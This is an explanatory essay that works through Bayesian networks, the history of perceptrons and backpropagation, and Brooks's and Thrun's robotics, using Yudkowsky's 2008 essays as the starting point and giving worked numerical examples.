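A Bayesian network for this problem has three variables, with arrows from burglary and earthquake to alarm. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. In Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, a burglary has a probability of 0.001 and an earthquake 0.002. The alarm rings with probability 0.95 if both happen, 0.94 with only a burglary, 0.29 with only an earthquake, and 0.001 with neither.

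To get the probability of any complete situation, one multiplies the entries that apply:

P(burglary, earthquake, alarm) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake)

There are four ways for the alarm to ring:

| Burglary | Earthquake | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.001 × 0.002 × 0.95 | 0.0000019 |
| yes | no | 0.001 × 0.998 × 0.94 | 0.0009381 |
| no | yes | 0.999 × 0.002 × 0.29 | 0.0005794 |
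| no | no | 0.999 × 0.998 × 0.001 | 0.0009970 |
| | | Total | 0.0025164 |

The two rows with a burglary add up to 0.00094, which is 37% of the total, so the alarm has raised the probability of a burglary from 0.1% to 37%. The probability rises no higher because burglaries are so rare that the alarm rings slightly more often for no reason than because of a burglary.

If the householder then learns of an earthquake, only the two rows with an earthquake remain. The probability of a burglary becomes 0.0000019 / 0.0005813, or about 0.3%. This is called explaining away. Once someone observes a common effect of two independent causes, evidence for one cause makes the other less likely. No separate rule for retracting conclusions is needed. A burglary is still about three times as likely as on an ordinary day, because the alarm is more likely to ring with a burglar and an earthquake than with an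 earthquake alone, so the rule "earthquake and alarm, so no burglar" was too strong.

The police report is one more variable, with an arrow leading to it from burglary. Suppose, for illustration, that the police report 90% of burglaries and falsely report a burglary on one day in 100,000.

| What the householder has learned | Probability of a burglary |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% |
| Alarm | 37% |
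| Alarm, and no earthquake | 48% |
| Alarm and earthquake | 0.3% |
| Police report | 98.9% |
| Police report and earthquake | 98.9% |
| Police report, alarm and earthquake | 99.7% |

As Yudkowsky wanted, learning of the earthquake undermines the conclusion that there was a burglary if it rests on the alarm, but not if it rests on the police report. This result requires an arrow from the burglary to the report. If the police only assumed a burglary because they heard the alarm, the arrow should run from the alarm to the report, and the report would add no evidence beyond the alarm.

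A list of all the possible situations would give the same answers as the network. For burglary, earthquake and alarm, the list has eight rows, seven of which can vary freely, and the network needs six numbers, so it saves only one. But the list doubles with every new yes-or-no variable. With forty variables it has 1,099,511,627,776 rows, and Yudkowsky points out that collecting enough data to fill them in is a bigger problem than storing them. A network of the same forty variables needs at most 640 numbers if no variable has more than four parents. *A Review of Bayesian Networks and Structure Learning* (2012) finds the idea of splitting up a distribution in this way in a short article that the mathematician Arthur Cayley wrote in 1853.

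### Messages between neighbours

The calculation above went through every way the alarm could ring, which would take far too long in a large network. Pearl found a method in which each variable exchanges short messages with its immediate neighbours and combines what it receives, so no step requires an overview of the whole network.

When the alarm rings, the alarm node sends two numbers to the burglary node. They give the probability of the alarm if there was a burglary and if there wasn't. To calculate them, it averages over the earthquake, using the probability that the earthquake node has sent:

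- with a burglary: 0.002 × 0.95 + 0.998 × 0.94 = 0.94002
- without one: 0.002 × 0.29 + 0.998 × 0.001 = 0.001578

The burglary node multiplies these by its starting probabilities, 0.001 and 0.999, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and it gives 37% again. If there is news of an earthquake, the earthquake node sends a probability of 1 instead of 0.002. The alarm node's message changes to 0.95 and 0.29, which only slightly favours a burglary, and the burglary node's result falls to 0.3%. A police report would send its own message, 0.9 and 0.00001, which the burglary node would also multiply in.

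The burglary node never receives the information that there was an earthquake. It gets only two numbers from the alarm node, even if a hundred seismographs send data to the earthquake node. The network keeps track of where a belief came from by separating causal support (expectations passed down from causes) from evidential support (observations passed up from effects) in its messages.

The method is exact if the graph has no loops, meaning that no two nodes are connected by more than one route, whichever way the arrows point. Cutting any link then splits the graph in two, so a message over that link can summarise all the evidence on the far side, and no evidence arrives twice. A loop appears if the graph also includes power cuts, which tempt burglars and make the alarm misfire, because a power cut then affects the alarm both directly and through burglary. The same evidence can now travel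 by two routes, and nodes that exchange messages only with their neighbours may count it twice.

### Hearing an alarm and setting one off

If the householder presses the test button and the alarm rings, she should still put the chance of a burglar at 0.1%, not 37%. Pressing the button explains the noise and doesn't attract burglars.

Pearl writes the difference with a *do* operator:

- P(burglary | alarm) = 0.37
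- P(burglary | *do*(alarm)) = 0.001

The *do* marks an intervention, in which somebody sets a variable from outside instead of observing it. To calculate the result, one deletes the arrows into that variable, fixes its value, and leaves every other table unchanged. With no arrows into the alarm, its ringing is no longer evidence of a burglar. Intervening on a cause, however, still changes the probability of its effects. If the householder stages a break-in, the alarm rings with 94% probability, just as it would for a real one. In *Causality*, Pearl treats this asymmetry as what people mean when they say that one thing causes another.

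The probabilities alone don't capture this difference. A second network could start with the alarm, with arrows from it to burglary and earthquake and another arrow between those two. With suitable tables, it gives the same probability for every situation as the original. But if its arrows are read as causes, it implies that pressing the test button would lead to a burglary 37% of the time. A network is a causal model only if its arrows also give the right answers about interventions, which explains the title of the post *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*.

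Observation can still settle the direction of some arrows. If burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated in general but related on days when the alarm rings, the arrows probably point into the alarm. That inference assumes there are no hidden common causes and that the pattern isn't a coincidence. Observation can't settle other cases, such as Yudkowsky's example of recessions that lead to burglaries, which set off alarms. The same data would fit a chain that ran the other way, or a structure in which burglaries caused both recessions and alarms.

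"The Nature of Logic" contains the puzzle, the claim that Bayesian networks solve it, a quick description of the messages, and a reference to Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. It has no tables and doesn't mention interventions. The mathematics comes from Pearl and other researchers of the 1980s and 1990s. Yudkowsky knew about interventions but didn't use them when he argued that probability theory sets the standard for reasoning. Earlier in 2008 he had applied Pearl's method to the question of whether Kennedy would have been shot without Oswald, and he later reviewed Pearl's diagrams at length in a paper on decision theory.

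Two people could agree on every probability in the alarm example and still disagree about what the test button does. The blog post *Apparently I'm half-Bayesian* quotes Pearl as saying that he became a Bayesian in 1971 but now doubts that probability is the natural language for everything people know.

Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that the programmer can add the test button to the network as a third cause of the alarm. The householder then knows that the alarm rang and that she pressed the button, and ordinary probability theory gives 0.1% without any *do*. But someone had to know that the button acts on the alarm and has no connection with burglars, and probability theory doesn't supply that knowledge. So the probability claim holds here as a rule for updating beliefs, but anyone who wants to act on those beliefs also needs causal assumptions.

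### Outside the two camps

Bayesian networks were a good counterexample to the choice between logic and neural networks because they have the advertised strengths of both. Their nodes work in parallel without central control, they handle uncertainty, and they can learn from data, all of which promoters of neural networks had claimed as advantages of their own approach. Yet one can also prove from the axioms of probability that the networks' answers are correct, and proof was supposed to be logic's advantage. Yudkowsky denied that this made Bayesian networks a compromise between the two.

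One commenter wondered whether Bayesian networks were the new lemon glazing, although they had been around for 23 years. That criticism doesn't apply to this essay, because Yudkowsky mentioned them only to show that a third option existed, and one example is enough for that. Kevin Murphy's *A Brief Introduction to Graphical Models and Bayesian Networks* explains that the networks are called Bayesian because they use Bayes' rule for inference, and that people who reject Bayesian statistics can use them too.

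A better objection is that the networks have more in common with the Socrates database than Yudkowsky acknowledges. He mocked logical AI for its "suggestively named LISP tokens", symbols that seem meaningful only because a programmer has given them English names. "Burglary" is a token of the same kind. A person chose to include it as a variable, and a person or a separate device has to recognise when a burglary has happened. The network handles the symbols it is given much better than logic does, but most of the work that Yudkowsky said was done outside the Socrates program is still done outside the network.

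### What held the networks back

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for all networks would also give a fast method for a huge family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists think no such method exists. The proof encodes one kind of puzzle as a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition in a long list, where a condition might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each letter becomes a coin toss, each condition becomes a node, and further nodes check whether every condition holds. The probability that the last node is true is above zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so a method that always computed this probability quickly could solve all such puzzles quickly.

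Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answer is also NP-hard in general. A program that always answers "50%" is never wrong by more than 50 percentage points, and no fast method is guaranteed to do better on every question about a network with evidence in it, unless all those other puzzles have fast solutions too.

Both results are about the worst case. Networks without loops remain easy, and programs can often deal with a few loops by merging several nodes into one. But the merged node needs a row for every combination of values, so merging thirty yes-or-no variables takes about a billion rows. Yudkowsky knew about the problem and joked in "Logical or Connectionist AI?" that the approximations provably converge on the right answer, but people don't run them for long enough.

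The choice of variables was another obstacle. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who has worked at Yudkowsky's institute, points out that Pearl's method starts from a given collection of variables, and he thinks it handles abstraction poorly. He has proposed an alternative based on every way of dividing up the possibilities. The arrows in a Bayesian network also can't form a cycle, which is awkward for pairs such as exercise and body weight, each of which may affect the other. The usual fix is to have separate variables for each week or year, which makes the network bigger.

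These problems are worse for images and text. A photograph of a thousand by a thousand pixels contains three million numbers, none of which directly represents "cat". Neighbouring pixels are correlated because of objects and lighting that don't appear in the data as variables. A program would have to invent those hidden variables, then solve the same hard inference problem to work out their values for every training example. In text with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a table for the next word given only the previous two would need 125 trillion entries, and the next word may depend on one a page earlier.

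Simple graphical models worked well for a long time on problems that a short chain could describe reasonably well. Speech recognisers relied for decades on hidden Markov models, in which each moment of sound depends on a hidden state and each state depends on the one before. Neural networks displaced these models in the 2010s. The networks don't require a list of meaningful variables, and they compute an answer in a fixed number of steps.

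### Where people use them now

In 2026 people mostly use Bayesian networks and causal diagrams for problems whose variables they can name in advance. Forensic scientists use them to weigh several pieces of evidence together, and engineers use them to trace faults.

The message-passing method has spread much further, including to 5G phones, which use it to recover data from noisy radio signals. The transmitter adds extra bits so that certain groups of bits always have an even sum, and the phone passes messages between bits and groups until all the sums are even. This is a simplified version of the calculation that updated the burglary node. The graph connecting bits to groups has many loops, so the method isn't guaranteed to be exact, but it works well enough that engineers built it into the 5G standard.

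Medical researchers draw causal diagrams to decide which factors they should adjust for, and the alarm example shows why. Suppose a study of burglaries and earthquakes includes only houses where the alarm rang. Of these, 0.3% of the houses with an earthquake were burgled, compared with 48% of those without, so earthquakes seem to prevent burglaries. A study that includes only hospital patients can go wrong in the same way if two unrelated diseases both put people in hospital, and researchers can spot the problem in the diagram before they collect data.

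Pearl has recently worked on what can be inferred about individuals from a drug trial. Suppose 60% of treated patients recover and 50% of untreated ones. The drug could be saving 10% of patients and harming nobody, or saving 50% and stopping another 40% from recovering. Mueller and Pearl work on narrowing down such possibilities, and they complain that medical reports rarely give the two recovery rates separately. Doctors usually see only the difference, in this case ten percentage points.

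## From the perceptron to backpropagation: what a neural network is

Unlike a Bayesian network, a neural network can start from raw numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture, and training determines what its inner units respond to. Researchers took decades to achieve this. Yudkowsky summarises the history in "Logical or Connectionist AI?", starting with the perceptron of 1957. He explains the mathematics well, but his account of the history is less reliable.

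### Rosenblatt's perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted to explain how a brain could recognise things it had seen before. *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) describes a network with three kinds of unit. Sensory units detect light. Each association unit receives signals from a random set of sensory units, adds them up, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Response units do the same with the signals from the association units, and their output is the machine's answer. Training changes only how much each association unit's signal counts toward that answer.

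The laboratory also built a perceptron, the Mark I, which had 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid, 512 association units and eight response units. Its memory consisted of 512 adjustable resistors, which small electric motors turned during training.

Yudkowsky describes a simpler machine with inputs, a single output and nothing in between. He also describes the learning rule that became standard, in which the weights change only after a mistake. Take a unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It fires if

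w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and b, the bias, sets how easily the unit fires. If the unit stays silent when it should fire, the rule adds each input to its own weight and adds 1 to b. If it fires when it should stay silent, the rule subtracts them instead.

Suppose the unit has to learn "or", which means firing if at least one input is 1. If all three numbers start at zero and the unit goes through the four cases in order, it makes four mistakes:

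| Mistake | w₁ afterwards | w₂ afterwards | b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent at (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires at (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Silent at (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fires at (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After that it gets every case right. If some setting of the weights fits all the examples, this procedure always finds one after a finite number of corrections; otherwise, it keeps correcting the weights forever.

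### XOR

XOR, short for "exclusive or", means firing if exactly one of the inputs is 1. A single unit that computed it would have to meet four requirements:

- silent at (0, 0): b ≤ 0
- fires at (0, 1): w₂ + b > 0
- fires at (1, 0): w₁ + b > 0
- silent at (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two requirements for firing gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two for not firing gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. These can't both be true, so no amount of training will find weights that work. *Limitations & Breakthroughs* contains the same proof in a slightly different form.

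Two hidden units, which sit between the inputs and the output, solve the problem. The first, h₁, fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the second, h₂, fires if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output fires if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ (at least one) | h₂ (both) | h₁ − h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

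These numbers are easy to work out by hand but much harder for a network to learn. The examples include the right answer for the output but not for the hidden units, so when the output is wrong, the perceptron rule provides no way to tell which hidden unit to correct.

### Did one book end the research?

Yudkowsky writes that Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert pointed out the XOR problem in 1969, and that this halted neural network research for ten years. *Perceptrons* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) covers much more than XOR. It defines a perceptron as a weighted vote and asks what the vote can decide if each voter sees only a small part of a picture. XOR wasn't a serious obstacle for Rosenblatt's machine, which could compute it if one of the association units happened to detect when both inputs were on.

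One of their theorems is about whether all the parts of a drawing are connected. A long drawing in two pieces can be designed so that a change at either end joins the pieces, but changes at both ends leave it in two pieces. For the perceptron to classify these drawings correctly, the total vote for the original must be below the threshold, and each change alone must add enough votes to pass it. Because no voter can see both ends, making both changes adds both amounts, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the drawing as connected. This is the XOR argument again, with the ends of the drawing as the two inputs.

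Minsky and Papert also thought the guarantee of success after a finite number of corrections was worth little, because a machine that tried every setting would eventually find one that worked too. They believed learning at a useful speed requires a good deal of structure from the start.

Perceptron research was already going poorly before the book came out. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines did well on very simple problems but got worse quickly as the problems became harder. Rosenblatt himself had reported a serious limit in 1958. His perceptron could learn to name the colour of whatever was on the left, but naming "the object left of the square" was usually too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things.

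Research also continued after 1969, with Shun-ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Stephen Grossberg in the United States all working on neural networks in the 1970s. The book probably still did damage, because people thought it proved more than it did. According to The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*, it had shown serious limitations in one class of neural nets, but readers took it as proof that neural nets in general were not viable as models of the mind.

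### The comment signed "Marvin Minsky"

Someone using the name Marvin Minsky commented on Yudkowsky's essay and accused him of repeating misinformation from people who hadn't read the book. The name doesn't prove that Minsky wrote the comment, so its arguments have to be judged on their merits.

The commenter's main point, that backpropagation doesn't refute any theorem in the book, is right. The theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, so a better way of searching for weights can't affect them.

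Yudkowsky replied that he had never said otherwise. He wrote that perceptrons can't learn XOR, and that nobody needs to extend the proof to perceptrons with more layers because "multilayer linear = linear".

That is true of units that pass on a weighted sum. If one layer computes h = 2x + 1 and the next computes 3h, the result is 6x + 3, which a single layer could have computed. But a perceptron's units compare the sum with a threshold and output 0 or 1, and the XOR network works only because its hidden units do this. If they passed on their sums instead, h₁ would be x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 and h₂ would be x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. Their difference would be 1 for all inputs, so the output unit would always fire.

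Yudkowsky was more careful in his essay than in his reply. He wrote in the essay that extra layers don't help if the units are linear, and that nobody knew how to train a network with nonlinear hidden units. Minsky and Papert had also considered perceptrons with a middle layer of threshold units, which they called Gamba perceptrons.

The commenter also went too far in thinking, admittedly without proof, that a network without loops needs about as many layers as the picture has points to recognise connectedness. Far fewer are enough. One pair of layers can work out which points are joined by a path of up to two steps, the next pair can extend this to four steps, and the next to eight. A picture with a million points takes twenty doublings, so a little over forty layers are enough. *Minsky The Theorist* places connectedness in a class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working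 memory, and similarly shallow networks exist for all of them.

But each doubling in this design takes about 10^18 units, one for every combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. The commenter was right that such networks need a lot of computing resources for this kind of problem, and training might not find a solution even though one exists. Yudkowsky similarly replied that he wouldn't be surprised if nobody had trained a network to recognise connectedness, because most networks of the time detected local features.

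### One step of backpropagation

A threshold unit's output jumps from 0 to 1, so a tiny change in a weight usually has no effect and gives no clue about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, used units with a smooth output instead:

output = 1 / (1 + e^(−total input))

The output now rises gradually from 0 to 1, and a small change in any weight makes a small change in the error. The chain rule of calculus gives the size of that change. If a weight affects the error through a hidden unit and then the output, its effect on the error is the product of the effects at each step.

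Suppose an input x feeds a hidden unit through weight w, and the hidden unit's output h feeds the output unit through weight v. This example omits biases for simplicity. Let x = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 2, and let the desired output d be 0. The formula gives h = 0.622. The output unit therefore receives 2 × 0.622 = 1.245, and its output y is 0.776. The error is E = ½(y − d)² = 0.301.

To find out how w affects the error, one works backwards from the error:

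| Effect | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| of the output on the error | y − d | 0.776 |
| of the output unit's total input on its output | y(1 − y) | 0.174 |
| of h on that total input | v | 2 |
| of the hidden unit's total input on h | h(1 − h) | 0.235 |
| of w on that total input | x | 1 |
| Product: effect of w on the error | | 0.063 |

Raising w would increase the error, so w should go down. With a step size of 1, it drops by 0.063, from 0.5 to 0.437. The calculation for v multiplies the first two values by h: 0.776 × 0.174 × 0.622 = 0.084. So v drops from 2 to 1.916. Together, these changes lower the output from 0.776 to 0.762 and the error from 0.301 to 0.290. Training repeats this step over many examples, usually many times.

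The calculation for v reuses the first two values from the calculation for w. In a larger network, a program works back through the layers in this way and calculates each shared part only once. If a unit feeds several others, the program adds up its effects through all of them. Backpropagation finds the effects of a million weights with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Nudging one weight at a time and running the network again to see whether the error falls would take a million runs.

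Rumelhart and colleagues also showed that the hidden units learned useful categories. One of their networks learned facts about two family trees, such as who Colin's aunts were. It had a separate input for each of the 24 people, and those inputs didn't indicate who was related to whom. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it got the other four right. One hidden unit came to represent a person's generation, and another the branch of the family. Unlike "human" in the Socrates database, these categories came from training, although people still chose the 24 names and the twelve relationships.

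The commenter had also objected that this kind of training gets stuck at solutions that no small change can improve, even though better ones exist. Rumelhart and colleagues agreed this could happen, but they had seen it cause real trouble only in networks with barely enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections usually fixed it.

### Seventeen years

Yudkowsky found backpropagation so simple in retrospect that he would have expected it to follow the perceptron within a few hours, or three days at most, but it took seventeen years, from 1957 to 1974. He cited this delay in reply to people who thought work on Friendly AI could wait because AI was thirty years away. He argued that if such a simple idea took seventeen years, a theory of how to make AI safe could easily take more than thirty.

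Paul Werbos set out the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but he wasn't the first to use the mathematics. Papernotes' *Backprop* credits him and Seppo Linnainmaa with deriving it independently in the 1970s. Linnainmaa was a student in Helsinki who wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, and his 1970 thesis wasn't about neural networks. The Chess Programming Wiki lists an earlier forerunner, a 1960 article by Henry Kelley on the best flight paths for aircraft.

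Rosenblatt also used the name early. The contents pages of his *Principles of Neurodynamics* (1962) list a section on "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures". His method was probably different, since he argues in the preceding section that corrections have to be partly random, which backpropagation doesn't require.

| Year | Work | Years after 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Kelley on flight paths | 3 |
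| 1962 | Rosenblatt's "back-propagating" procedures | 5 |
| 1970 | Linnainmaa on rounding errors | 13 |
| 1974 | Werbos's thesis | 17 |
| 1986 | Rumelhart and colleagues on hidden units | 29 |

Seventeen years is therefore a defensible figure, but the mathematics wasn't the main obstacle, since engineers were already using much of it by 1960. It took much longer for someone to apply it to smooth units and convince other researchers that the hidden units learned something. Rumelhart and colleagues mention that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently found versions of the procedure. Yudkowsky's lesson about the slow pace of mathematics doesn't quite fit this history, but his warning about schedules still holds, because a useful method can exist for years before the people who need it notice it.

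### Newton, Aristotle and the newspapers

Yudkowsky saw a neural network as just a system with "continuous parameters and differentiable behavior" that improves by following a slope, as in the worked example. He thought this involved deeper mathematics than the syllogism about Socrates, and compared the two to Newton and Aristotle. He also thought a network was easier to analyse than a logical database, because more of the work happens inside the computer, where he could inspect it. But in a book chapter published the same year, he called neural networks opaque. Both can be true, since someone can read every weight in a network without knowing what the weights mean.

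Yudkowsky's complaint that neural networks were sold as a revolt against reason fits what newspapers wrote better than what scientists said. In 1962, Rosenblatt was already objecting to press coverage, including a headline about a "Frankenstein Monster" designed by a Navy robot. He insisted that the perceptron was mainly a model of the brain and only secondarily a tool for pattern recognition.

Rosenblatt saw himself as an opponent of the logical approach. In 1958, he called his position "connectionist", long before the 1982 paper that Dennett credits with the name. He wrote that he had formulated his model "in terms of probability theory rather than symbolic logic", a preference Yudkowsky shared fifty years later.

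*Parallel Distributed Processing*, the two-volume book that made connectionism popular in the 1980s, offers better support for the complaint. In The Daily Papert, Papert objects to the book's "fairy-tale tone" about earlier research and to connectionism's "sustaining myth" that the discoveries behind much more powerful networks had all come later.

### "Failure By Analogy"

Networks also appealed to people because they seemed to resemble the brain. In his next essay, "Failure By Analogy", Yudkowsky attacks the argument that because the brain is a massively parallel network and is intelligent, a program that is a massively parallel network should be intelligent too.

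The inference is invalid because two things can share one property and differ in others. An earthworm also has a network of neurons. An alchemist who puts lemon glazing on lead makes it yellow, but doesn't turn it into gold. Some early flying machines flapped their wings as birds do, but didn't fly. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but their final calculations were about air and lift, and their aircraft would have flown just as well if birds had never existed.

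Yudkowsky also thought that a network trained by backpropagation resembled a brain about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim, and that all they shared was "the spiderwebby look". Rumelhart and colleagues had themselves written that their procedure was "not a plausible model of learning in brains".

Some readers thought Yudkowsky was too hard on analogies. One asked whether he was only recommending better ones, and another defended analogies as a good way to generate guesses, if someone then checks them. Yudkowsky had already accepted this for mathematics, where a proof can follow the guess.

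But the invalid brain analogy doesn't show that neural networks would fail. Yudkowsky had warned a day earlier against treating a conclusion as false because someone argued for it badly, writing that "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". In the later essay, he gives good reasons to ignore one argument for neural networks but says very little about what networks can do.

An invalid argument can also provide some evidence. Suppose that half of the designs capable of general intelligence are networks of simple units that learn, compared with a tenth of all other designs. If someone gives a new design a 1% chance of being capable and then finds out that it is such a network, Bayes' rule raises the chance to about 5%. That is a large increase, although failure is still far more likely. The brain also proves that at least one network of neurons is intelligent, but its existence doesn't show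 how to find the right connections.

Yudkowsky suggested that the brain's abilities might instead come from the enormous selection pressure behind its design, and that neurons are only the material evolution had available. This could well be right, but it is less discouraging for neural networks than he made it sound, because backpropagation also improves a design through a long series of small steps. If the amount of improvement matters more than the material, it was worth asking what a network could do with vastly more training, but Yudkowsky didn't raise that question in the essay.

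### The revival of deep networks

The 2008 essays don't mention that networks with many layers were already making a comeback.

The worked example shows one of the problems that had limited such networks. Each smooth unit multiplied the effect by a small number, first 0.174 and then 0.235, and this number can never exceed 0.25. If the weights are around 1, ten layers of such units shrink the effect to less than a millionth, so the layers nearest the input hardly learn.

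In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton, who had co-written the 1986 paper, published a way around this with Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh. They trained one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the output of the layer below, without any labels, and a final round of training adjusted all the layers together. On a standard test of handwritten digits, their network had an error rate of 1.25%, compared with 1.4% for the best support vector machine, a leading rival method. This was a small improvement on an easy problem, so a sceptic in 2008 could reasonably have been unimpressed.

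The result that convinced most researchers came in 2012, in a competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Programs trained on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category wasn't among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a combination of neural networks that had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Combining networks explains only a little of the gap, because one of their networks alone had an error rate of about 18%.

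They used backpropagation, much as Hinton and his colleagues had described it in 1986, and a layout from the 1980s that applies the same small set of weights to every part of the picture. But each network had about 60 million weights, and training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

They also used hidden units that output zero for a negative total and otherwise passed the total on unchanged, so an active unit multiplied the effect by 1 instead of by 0.25 or less. During training they randomly switched off half the units in some layers, which stopped the network from relying too heavily on any particular combination of units. They added shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures to the training data. They did not use the layer-by-layer training that had revived the field six years earlier.

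Nobody could have run this experiment when Yudkowsky wrote his essays, because ImageNet didn't come out until 2009. But he was judging networks by their mathematics and their marketing, which gave little indication of what an old method would do with a million photographs and much faster chips.

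## Robots with and without a model of the world

On 13 November 2008, four days before he refused to choose between logic and neural networks, Yudkowsky made a related complaint in *Selling Nonapples*, an essay comparing the work of two roboticists. Rodney Brooks built robots out of simple reflexes, with no central model of their surroundings. Sebastian Thrun led the team behind Stanley, a driverless car that won a 212 km desert race in 2005. Its software constantly estimated where the car was and how far off that estimate might be. Yudkowsky thought Thrun had given programmers methods they could use, while Brooks had mostly told them what to avoid.

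### The leg that lifts higher

Suppose a six-legged robot walks into a brick. A conventional program would locate the brick, add it to a map, plan a path around it and then move the legs. Brooks's program just lifts a leg higher when something blocks it, and nothing in the software represents the brick.

Brooks called this design the subsumption architecture. The walking robot in Brooks (1989), *A Robot That Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network*, ran on 57 small programs that sent each other messages, many of which were copies, one for each leg. Each program had its own clock, which ticked about every 0.04 seconds, and the clocks were not synchronized. To settle conflicts, a program could block or replace a message between two others for two ticks, and it kept control for as long as it kept sending messages.

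Brooks added behaviours one at a time. The robot first stood up, then walked, then balanced on uneven ground and lifted its legs over obstacles, and eventually followed a person by their body heat. The earlier behaviours still worked when he switched off the later ones. Brooks reported that the robot walked better as the network grew, and he hoped the work would offer a hint about how to build much larger networks automatically.

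Yudkowsky objected that the programmer has to make all these reflexes together produce sensible behaviour. It's easy to see what the leg reflex does alone, but much harder in combination with dozens of others. He had heard that few commercial systems used subsumption because it was nearly impossible to program. He mentioned one big exception, the Roomba vacuum cleaner, made by Brooks's company iRobot.

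### Wagons made of nonwood

In Yudkowsky's comparison, some workers are building a wooden wagon that keeps catching fire. One of them says they should build it from "nonwood". But iron and water are both nonwood, so he still hasn't named a material.

Yudkowsky thought "asynchronous" also ruled out one design without choosing another. Running programs in step is one way to stop them interfering with each other, and a programmer who gives that up needs another way. Subsumption was also not serial, not centralised, and not based on knowledge or planning, and he thought each "not" left a huge range of designs open. "They aren't choices. They're just protests", he wrote. The lemon glazing argument, which he published four days later, makes a similar leap from the failure of one approach to the promise of another.

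A good architecture, in his view, makes choices so that the programmer doesn't have to. Someone who uses a standard library to store a list doesn't need to decide how the computer arranges it in memory. A programmer working in raw machine code can write any program but has to handle every detail. He connected this with a trade-off in learning, where strong assumptions let a program learn faster if they fit the world and slow it down if they don't.

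### Where is the car?

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the race in the Mojave Desert. None of the 15 robots in the first attempt, in 2004, got further than 5% of the course. A year later five of 23 finished, and Stanley was the fastest, at just under seven hours. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006), in *Stanley*, describe how it worked. Two hours before the start, the organisers gave each team a list of 2,935 points along the route, with speed limits and the width of the permitted corridor. The list gave the software a route across the desert, but the software still had to find the road within the corridor and avoid the rocks.

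The software also updated its estimates of Stanley's position, speed and orientation a hundred times a second, using satellite signals, motion sensors and the turning of the wheels. None of these sources is exact, so the software combined them with a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to more precise information.

Suppose the satellite signal puts the car 20 m past a marker, with a typical error of 1 m, and the wheels suggest 23 m, with a typical error of 2 m. The precision of a reading is 1 divided by the square of its typical error, which gives 1 for the satellite and 0.25 for the wheels. The combined estimate is

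(1 × 20 + 0.25 × 23) / (1 + 0.25) = 20.6 m

The weighted average has a typical error of 1 / √1.25, or about 0.89 m, so even the poorer reading improves the estimate. A plain average would give 21.5 m with a typical error of about 1.12 m, which is worse than using the satellite alone. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and nothing else is known about the position, Bayes' rule gives the same answer as the weighted average.

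The filter then repeats the process. If the car drives about 5 m, its predicted position is 25.6 m. The wheels may have slipped, so the squared error grows, say from 0.8 to 1. A new satellite reading of 25.0 m also has a typical error of 1 m, so the filter gives it the same weight as the prediction. The new estimate is 25.3 m, with a typical error of 0.71 m. Stanley used a version of the filter that tracked 15 quantities at once and could handle curved relationships between them.

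When the satellite signal was good, the software allowed for the car moving in any direction, including skidding. When the signal disappeared, it used the stronger assumption that the car moved only in the direction it was pointing. This assumption is less accurate on slippery ground, but it kept the position estimate from drifting. In one test on a paved road, the estimate was off by only 1.7 m after 1.3 km without satellite signals. This illustrates Yudkowsky's point that strong assumptions are most useful when there is little data.

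### Which ground is safe?

Five lasers on the roof measured the height of the ground ahead. The simplest rule for finding obstacles is to look for two nearby points whose heights differ by more than 15 cm. But if the software's estimate of the car's tilt is off by half a degree, a point 30 m away appears about 26 cm too high or too low. With this rule, the software detected obstacles on 12.6% of the ground known to be drivable, and some of these false detections would have forced the car off the road.

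Thrun and colleagues noticed that the errors were much larger when the two measurements were further apart in time. A 20 cm step between points measured almost simultaneously is probably a rock, but the same step between points measured a second apart may only mean the car has wobbled. They replaced the simple rule with a probabilistic test in which the uncertainty about a height difference grows with the time between the measurements.

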